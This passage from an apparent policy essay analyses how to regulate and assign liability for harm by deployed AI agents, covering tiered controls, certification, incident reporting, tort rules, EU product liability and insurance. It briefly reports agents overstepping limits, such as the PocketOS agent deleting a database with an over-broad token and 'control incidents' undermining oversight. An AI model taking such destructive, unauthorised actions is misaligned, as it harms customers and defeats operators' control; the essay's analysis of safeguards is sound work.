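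A general duty of care would require each firm to take reasonable measures, as GDPR Article 32 does for personal data. The shop could reasonably do little, while the booking company would have to do more. The duty would also cover dangers that legislators had not foreseen. However, it would give the least help to the firms that need it most. A 40-person firm without a security specialist may not know what is reasonable until it has lost its database and a regulator explains what it should have done.

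Requirements could instead be stricter the more access an agent has and the harder its actions are to undo. The shop would need a limit on refunds and a regular check of a sample. The booking company would need the full list, including a backup that its agent's credential can't delete.

As a made-up example, suppose the full list costs a 40-person firm $30,000 a year, while the refund limit and sample checks cost $2,000.

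| | Shop, full list | Shop, scaled rule | Booking company, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm without the controls | $6,000 | $6,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly harm with them | $1,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| Yearly cost of the controls | $30,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Net benefit | −$25,000 | $2,500 | $60,000 |

The booking company does the same under either rule. The shop prevents nearly as much harm with the two cheap controls, a cap on total daily refunds and a weekly check of the agent's work, as with the full list. If the cap is $1,000 a day, an error can cost at most about $7,000 before someone checks.

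The case for a public rule also depends on who is harmed. It is weak for excess refunds, which mostly cost the shop its own money, so the shop already has a reason to prevent them. It is stronger for the booking company's database, because much of the loss falls on hotels and their guests. The shop can also harm customers by wrongly refusing refunds. A spending limit doesn't prevent that, so customers need a way to reach a person who can overrule the agent.

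### A tiered system in practice

Some firms already sort their agents' work this way. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in license fees. Before the switch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

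| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the automated decisions every two weeks.

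The scheme saves the engineers' attention for a minority of requests, which should make their reviews better. But its lowest tier shows how hard reversibility is to judge. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible because the company can reset a password again or withdraw the access, but neither step undoes what somebody read in the meantime. If a thief posing as an employee asks for a reset, the thief is also the user who confirms it, and an audit two weeks later may come after the thief has taken the data. IMDA presents the case as an example of good practice and reports no incident rates, so the case shows that tiers are workable but not that they are safer.

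A legal version would need to base the tier on everything the agent's credential can do, including things its task doesn't involve. PocketOS's token was meant for managing web domains, so a tier based on that purpose would have been low. The shop's agent could also be placed in too low a tier if the key that issues refunds can also send money to any bank account. Basing tiers on credentials would also give firms a reason to ask providers for narrower keys, since a narrower key would mean fewer duties.

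Firms should also treat an agent's action as reversible only if they have tested that they can undo it. For example, a firm that restored its database from a separate backup last month could treat edits to that database as reversible. Reading sensitive data still belongs in a higher tier because a leak is permanent. Thousands of small edits can also be harder to undo than one large one, even if each is reversible.

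Firms could still game the tiers by adding a human approval step that nobody takes seriously. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Very few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving everything without checking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. An inspector could tell which by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

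No study has compared these three designs for agents, so the choice rests on reasoning and older evidence about controls. A scaled rule seems best for known dangers, backed by a general duty to cover those a list would miss. Prescribed controls make the most sense in the top tier, where the same few measures are almost always worth their cost.

### Does certification identify safer firms?

A regulator could rely on certificates instead of inspecting every firm, but certified firms may have been safer before they applied. Despite this selection effect, a customer can still use a certificate to find a careful supplier. But it is a serious problem for a government considering making the certificate compulsory, because careless firms won't become careful merely by being certified.

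Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. The government says that organizations that use its controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The official evaluation, published in 2024, relied largely on surveys and interviews, in which most users were confident that the controls protected them from common attacks. The claims figure is more interesting evidence, because confidence has been a poor indicator of security elsewhere in this field.

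The figure still combines the effect of certification with existing differences between the firms that certify and those that don't. Suppose that 100 in 10,000 uncertified firms make a claim in a year, compared with 8 in 10,000 certified ones, a difference of 92 percent. If the certified firms were already careful and only 20 in 10,000 would have made a claim without the scheme, it reduced claims by 60 percent. If 9 in 10,000 would have, it reduced them by about 11 percent.

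Workplace safety offers a better-designed comparison. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, by matching certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. They found signs that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but they also estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 percent relative to the matched workplaces. That reduction is worth having, but it is far smaller than 92 percent. Matching can't remove every difference between workplaces, since a new manager might both seek certification and fix dangerous machines. Injuries at work are also only a loose analogy for agents' mistakes.

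Studies of ISO 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security, have mixed results and often measure financial performance rather than security. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found no clear financial benefit from certification, while Podrecca and colleagues (2022) found that certified firms became more profitable. Neither result shows whether the firms had fewer incidents.

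An ISO 27001 certificate might also not cover the agent, because the firm chooses which parts of its business to include and could leave out the department that runs the agent. Cyber Essentials recommends backups but doesn't require them, so the booking company could pass without ever having restored its database. A useful certificate for deployers would name the agents it covers, list what their credentials give them access to, and lapse when that access grows.

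### Paperwork and small firms

Rules can lead firms to produce documents without making their systems safer. Before the EU postponed its rules, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that small and medium-sized deployers often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that the real evidence is a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Most mid-sized companies also have a record-keeping policy, but many can't show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

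Box-ticking is a familiar problem, as Knight Capital's compliance certificate showed. Inspectors can reduce it by asking firms to demonstrate their procedures. For example, a firm without a working backup can still write a recovery policy, but it can't restore a database in front of an inspector.

The costs burden small firms most, because a policy or an audit costs a 40-person company nearly as much as a larger one. Exempting small firms would be simple, and EU law often does so, but it may remove the rule where it would help most. In their research on hospitals, Kwon and Johnson found that compliance improved security only at operationally immature organizations, which are presumably also the ones that find compliance hardest.

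Lawmakers could instead require providers to do some of the work. When Railway added a delay to deletions made by software, every customer gained the protection without hiring anyone. A provider can build narrowly scoped credentials and separate backups once for thousands of small firms. Those firms would then need only a few duties of their own, such as choosing the narrowly scoped credentials and testing the backups.

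### Reporting incidents

Better incident reports would help to determine how much these practices matter, but current rules require firms to report only some incidents and few details about the agents involved. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will cover serious incidents with high-risk systems. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, but mostly from medium-sized and large organizations. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach can include accidental loss or destruction, so a firm whose agent deletes customer records may have to notify the authorities even if no attacker was involved. The GDPR does not require that notice to describe the agent's access.

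NIST, NSA and CISA offer a definition made for agents, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. A near miss is an event that came close to being one. The definition would include the PocketOS deletion. It excludes cases where an attacker instructs the agent, and it might not cover a payment agent that follows its rules but misreads an invoice. But it includes actions that harmed nobody. A count of control incidents would therefore measure how often agents escaped their limits rather than how much harm they caused.

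To support research on organizational maturity, incident reports should include what the agent did, what harm followed, what its credentials could access, which control failed or was missing, and how the firm recovered. Near-miss reports should identify the control that worked. To calculate incident rates, regulators would also need to know how many agents firms run and roughly how many actions those agents take. They could collect those numbers once a year from a sample of deployers, including firms with nothing to report, or from cloud providers.

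Mandatory reporting would not remove detection bias, and firms that fear a fine may avoid looking for incidents. American aviation has addressed a similar problem since the 1970s by having pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar arrangement for agents could encourage firms to share near misses, while a regulator would still receive reports of serious harm to outsiders. Reporting could sensibly begin with deleted customer databases and payments to the wrong account, because they are hard to miss.

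## Who should pay when a deployed agent causes harm?

Deployers and developers should probably each pay for the harm that results from precautions they failed to take, because each controls some precautions that the other does not. But the threat of paying changes a firm's behavior only if the firm has money to lose and its victims can prove what happened. A firm with few assets and no logs may meet neither condition, so liability may have the least effect on the firms with the weakest controls.

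### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Suppose the agent at the 40-person booking company deletes the hotels' reservations, and the hotels and their guests lose money.

Under negligence, the company that deployed the agent pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. If it was careful, the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays either way, as a firm that uses explosives usually must if it damages a neighbor's house. Product liability applies mainly to the firm that made the agent. The victims must show that the product was defective, but usually not that its maker was careless.

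*The Costs of Accidents* (Calabresi, 1970) proposes choosing among such rules by how well they minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This generally means placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With agents, who that is depends on the precaution. The booking company can give its agent a narrower credential in an afternoon, but only its cloud provider can add a delay to every deletion.

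### A $20,000 precaution

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a comparison of costs and risks. For a precaution that lowers a risk without removing it, the Hand formula becomes:

> skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost < reduction in probability × size of the harm

Suppose losing the database would cost the hotels and guests $1 million, and the chance of this is 5 percent a year. An access-control project costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $10,000 a year. This $40,000 saving is more than the project costs, so a company that skips the project is negligent.

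Courts seldom have such numbers, but they can reason the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made unauthorized, irreversible actions by agents foreseeable, so a deployer can't excuse itself by pointing out that agents are unpredictable. The fact that most firms give their AI too much access isn't a full defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had radios.

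The incentive changes if the booking company has only $200,000 to lose, including the value of its future business, because it can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders.

| What the firm can lose | Expected payment without the project | Expected payment with it | Gain from the project | Worth $20,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Just breaks even |
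| $1 million or more | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The poorest firm skips a project that would save other people far more than it costs. The table is based on strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that did the project would owe nothing, so its gain could reach $10,000, which is still only half the project's cost.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that firms have less reason to prevent harm when they lack the assets to pay for it in full. This matters for organizational maturity if firms with few assets also tend to have weak controls. That is plausible for firms deploying agents, but nobody seems to have measured it.

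Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares liability and regulation on four points. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it costs less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when firms couldn't pay for the harm they cause or might never face a lawsuit. Agents raise all four issues, which is a good argument for combining them. A regulator could require a few basic controls from every firm whose agent could do serious harm, and liability would give richer firms a reason to do more.

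Compulsory insurance is another remedy. If the booking company had to insure the full $1 million, a fair premium would be $50,000 without the project and $10,000 with it. Even a firm with $200,000 would then do the project. But this works only if the insurer can check the controls. If it charges every firm the same premium, insurance removes the small incentive the firm had to do the project.

Negligence also has a gap that affects rich firms. After the project, victims still bear $10,000 of expected harm. If the agent earns the company $25,000 a year before the cost of the project, the company keeps $5,000 and continues to use the agent, even though the harm to others exceeds that profit. Under strict liability, the company would lose $5,000 a year and switch the agent off. Shavell made this general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

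### When the developer could have helped

The agent's developer can also take precautions. Suppose the developer could make the agent ask for confirmation before any mass deletion, and that this would cost $2,000 per customer per year and prevent 40 percent of accidents.

| Precautions taken | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
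| Neither | 5% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Developer's only | 3% | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| Deployer's only | 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | 0.6% | $6,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 |

The best result needs both the developer's $2,000 precaution and the deployer's $20,000 precaution. If only one of the two firms is liable, the other has no legal reason to pay for its precaution.

Splitting every loss equally doesn't solve this because the deployer would still skip its project. Once the developer has acted, the project prevents another $24,000 of harm, but a deployer that pays half of each loss saves only $12,000. A fault-based rule works better because a party that skips a worthwhile precaution must pay the whole loss. The deployer would then expect to pay $30,000 if it skipped its project, and the developer would expect to pay $10,000 if it left out the confirmation step. Both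 do better by acting, even if they would still have to pay for the remaining $6,000 of harm.

Bargaining can weaken this objection to sole liability. A deployer that is liable for everything should be willing to pay up to $4,000 more for an agent with the confirmation step, which is enough to cover the developer's cost. But this works only if customers can tell which product is safer. Even after the incident, PocketOS and Railway couldn't agree on what kind of token the customer could have chosen.

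### When nobody can show what the agent did

The calculations so far assume that victims always win their cases. If they can prove what happened only half the time, even a rich firm's gain from the access-control project falls from $40,000 to $20,000, which at most covers the project's cost.

Logs affect a victim's odds of winning, and the deployer usually controls the logs. If victims win 80 percent of cases against firms with good logs and 30 percent against firms without, deleting the logs cuts a firm's expected payout by more than half. A careless firm therefore has a reason to keep poor records, which also saves money on storage.

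The usual remedy is a presumption, where a court assumes a disputed fact unless the firm proves otherwise. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), written for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed one for missing records. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it recommended presuming whatever condition of liability the missing information would have proved. If the record of the agent's commands were missing, a court could presume that the agent deleted the bookings, but not how much each hotel lost.

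Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would apply such a presumption to whichever party controlled the logging system. This matters because a small deployer may depend on its provider to keep records. Yao would also let courts treat selective or self-serving logs as evidence against the firm that designed them. Otherwise a firm could satisfy the rule with thousands of harmless entries and no record of deletions.

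A presumption against a firm whose logs are missing is a good idea when the law already required the record and the firm could have kept it. It puts little burden on a careful firm, and it makes missing logs a disadvantage in court. It is harder to defend when nobody told the firm what to record, because almost any log will lack some detail that matters later. The firm should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as the cloud provider's own activity records. But a presumption doesn't help if the firm has too few assets to pay for the harm.

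### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the autonomy defense

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to deployers that blame their software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but in fact the airline did not accept applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had written. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

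The tribunal found Air Canada negligent without examining how the airline had tested the chatbot. It inferred a lack of reasonable care from the misleading answer and the airline's weak excuses, which in practice comes close to strict liability. Air Canada also produced no proof of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. It didn't need a new statute to draw that conclusion from the missing evidence.

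The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's wrong answer rather than an agent's action. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, whereas a hotel whose bookings disappear has no similar record of the commands the agent ran.

A California statute, AB 316, rules out a related defense. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, which reproduces the law, the defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, or the fault of others. The booking company could therefore still argue that the developer was at fault.

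AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which the defense the bill bars had succeeded. It also noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their claim, which means the bill doesn't help a victim who can't show what the agent did.

### Whom the new EU product rules reach

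The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive covers only products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Many will miss that deadline. By September, three of the 27 had finished and 12 had drafts, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on December 4.

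The directive does not apply to most deployers, because a firm that only uses another company's agent is not a manufacturer. It does apply to a firm that builds an agent for its own use, sells one under its own brand, or substantially modifies one and then puts it into service. Connecting a customer-service agent to factory machinery might count as a substantial modification, because it could create a danger that the developer did not foresee. Narrowing or widening a credential for an ordinary task probably would not count.

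The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, and only harm to people, not companies.

| Harm from a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| It injures a patient | Yes |
| It deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, unless the customer can get them back at no cost |
| It deletes a hotel's bookings | No, because the data are professional |
| It sends a customer's money to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
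| It leaks a customer's private messages | No, though data protection law may apply |

Most of the agent incidents described so far would therefore fall outside it. The PocketOS deletion destroyed business records, and the wholesaler's duplicate payments were financial losses.

Where the directive does apply, a developer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. The developer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a careless deployer contributed, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the deployer afterward. This protects victims, but if the deployer can't pay, the developer bears the whole loss.

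A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires. These presumptions concern the product and its manufacturer, so they mostly do not affect a deployer that switches off logging or deletes its records. Logs may also be gone before an injured person sues, because the deadline is three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, while the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months.

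### The proposal that would have covered deployers

A second EU law, the proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have dealt with deployers more directly. It would have kept ordinary fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. If a firm disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system, the court would presume that the firm had breached its duty of care. If a deployer had ignored the instructions for use or failed to monitor the system, the court could presume that this fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

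The proposal would have rewarded logging and monitoring, which are part of organizational maturity. But its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so they probably would not have applied to a database agent. For systems that were not high-risk, a court would have presumed the causal link only if it was excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records the formal withdrawal that October. In 2020 the Parliament had asked for a stronger rule that would hold operators of high-risk AI strictly liable.

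The argument resumed in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is incomplete, because the Act mostly sets obligations for firms and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

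Two American federal proposals, neither of which is law, differ on whom to hold liable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed it as drafted, the hotels might be able to sue the developer even though the booking company chose the credential. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft that would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers.

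### Contracts move the loss

When one business causes another financial harm, contracts usually matter more than any of these laws. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because the parties could have agreed in advance who would bear them.

Standard software terms commonly disclaim the supplier's responsibility for what the product does and cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the booking company pays $12,000 a year for its agent and the agent causes a $1 million loss, the company may recover only $12,000. The booking company's own terms with the hotels may contain a similar cap, which would leave the hotels with most of the loss even though they had no say over the agent.

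Banks are starting to shift losses in the same way. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This discourages customers from sharing their login details, but it also leaves the bank with less reason to offer safer access, such as a credential that lets an agent read a balance but not move money.

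Contractual caps on liability are reasonable when the customer can judge the risk and take precautions. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a 40-person company usually has to accept the standard ones. Contracts also generally don't bind outsiders, and under the European Union's new product liability rules a manufacturer can't use one to avoid paying an injured person.

### Rewards for following a security framework

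Some American states give firms legal protection in return for good security. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a firm a defense against certain data breach lawsuits if its written security program reasonably follows a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Texas's SB 2610, in force since September 2025, covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It shields them only from exemplary damages, which are awarded on top of the victim's actual loss to punish the defendant.

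The Texas law also scales its requirements by firm size, so a small firm can tell what it has to do. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need a basic set of controls, and larger ones need a full framework.

There is little evidence that either law has improved security. Firms that claim the protection may already have been careful, the same selection effect that complicates certification. Researchers might be able to test the Texas law by comparing firms with just under 250 employees to firms with just over 250, before and after the law took effect.

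A safe harbor would probably have only a modest effect on the firms that most need help, because it motivates firms only as far as they fear liability. In the earlier example, a firm with $200,000 to lose faces an expected bill of $10,000. Even complete immunity is worth no more than that to the firm, so it still won't spend $20,000 to get it. Protection from exemplary damages alone is worth less.

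Both laws were written for breaches in which someone obtains data without authorization, not for accidents such as an agent deleting a database with its own credential. A new safe harbor could require controls that limit these accidents, such as narrow credentials and a backup that the agent can't delete.

Some proposals for AI have instead sought to limit developers' liability. California's SB 813, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, would have presumed that a developer was not liable if a designated private body had certified its AI. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from liability if they disclose how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Disclosure may help a customer choose a model, but it doesn't limit what an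 agent's credentials let it do. A broad shield would also leave the deployer as the only party to sue, and the deployer may be unable to pay.

### Can insurers make firms more careful?

An insurer can do some of a regulator's work. Before selling a cyber policy, it typically asks about login protection, backups and monitoring, and it can charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. Claims records, though flawed, give it some idea of which controls matter.

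Questionnaires are a weak check, however. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, alleging that it had overstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, leaving the firm without cover for a ransomware attack. The threat of cancellation encourages honest answers, but cancelling a policy can leave victims unpaid, which defeats one purpose of compulsory insurance.

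Some insurers are reducing their cover for AI risks. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, and they often excluded lost data already. The new exclusions therefore matter more for an agent that publishes a false accusation than for one that deletes a database. Cyber policies are more likely to cover the deleted database, but many focus on attacks, so a firm may need an additional clause for accidental system failures.

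Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that can pay when an AI product performs much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a security standard and an audit, which comes closest to setting premiums according to a firm's controls. None of these companies has published enough claims data to show that insured agents cause less harm.

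Insurance for agents is especially hard to price because many firms use the same few models. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss, expects about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the accidents are independent, it will very rarely see more than 20 claims in a year. If they all come from a faulty update to one model, the average is the same, but the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and claims from all 1,000 customers in the other, totaling $1 billion.

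That is a serious obstacle to compulsory insurance for every deployer. If insurers withdrew after a bad year, firms would have to switch off useful agents or break the law. SCL's *Liability for AI* reports that the 2019 expert group wanted compulsory insurance only where a technology exposes outsiders to increased risk. For agents, that rule could cover the booking company but not a shop whose agent issues small refunds.

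### Deployer, developer or both

The case for making deployers pay is that they profit from an agent and decide whether to use it, what it can access and when to stop it. Their customers also know whom to sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer probably has legal control of an agent if it keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that operators who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and limit what the agents can achieve. But the rule is meant to tighten control at a firm that has, for example, forgotten about an administrator's key. A better objection is that deployers can't repair a faulty product, and many couldn't pay for a large accident.

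Developers usually have more money than deployers, know more about how their models fail, and can fix a problem once for thousands of customers. They also choose which model to release, and in Anthropic's simulation, newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as an older one. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer that ignores discoverable signs of risk is in a weaker legal position than a tugboat operator that never acquired the means to know of the danger.

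But a developer can't see most of its customers' credentials. Suppose half of them do the $20,000 project, leaving $10,000 of expected harm each, and half skip it, leaving $50,000 each. If the developer pays for all the harm and can't tell the two groups apart, it has to raise its price by $30,000 for every customer. The careful firms then pay for the careless ones and have less reason to stay careful. Developers could reduce the problem by requiring certain controls and checking them automatically, although customers might not want a supplier inspecting their systems.

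Shared liability fits the facts best, since accidents often happen only when an agent attempts something harmful and has the access to do it. Its main drawback is the cost of deciding who was at fault, as in the dispute over the PocketOS deletion. A hotel owner who lost $5,000 in bookings can't afford that kind of dispute.

One solution is to let the victim collect the whole sum from either firm and let the two firms divide it later. The developer would then sometimes have to pay a bankrupt deployer's share. This is unfair to the developer, but it gives the developer a reason to refuse dangerous setups, such as an agent that can delete both a database and its only backup. To keep the deployer careful too, the developer should be able to recover money from a deployer that ignored a clear warning or turned off a safeguard. The developer's standard contract should not be able to shift liability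 for the developer's own mistakes onto the deployer.
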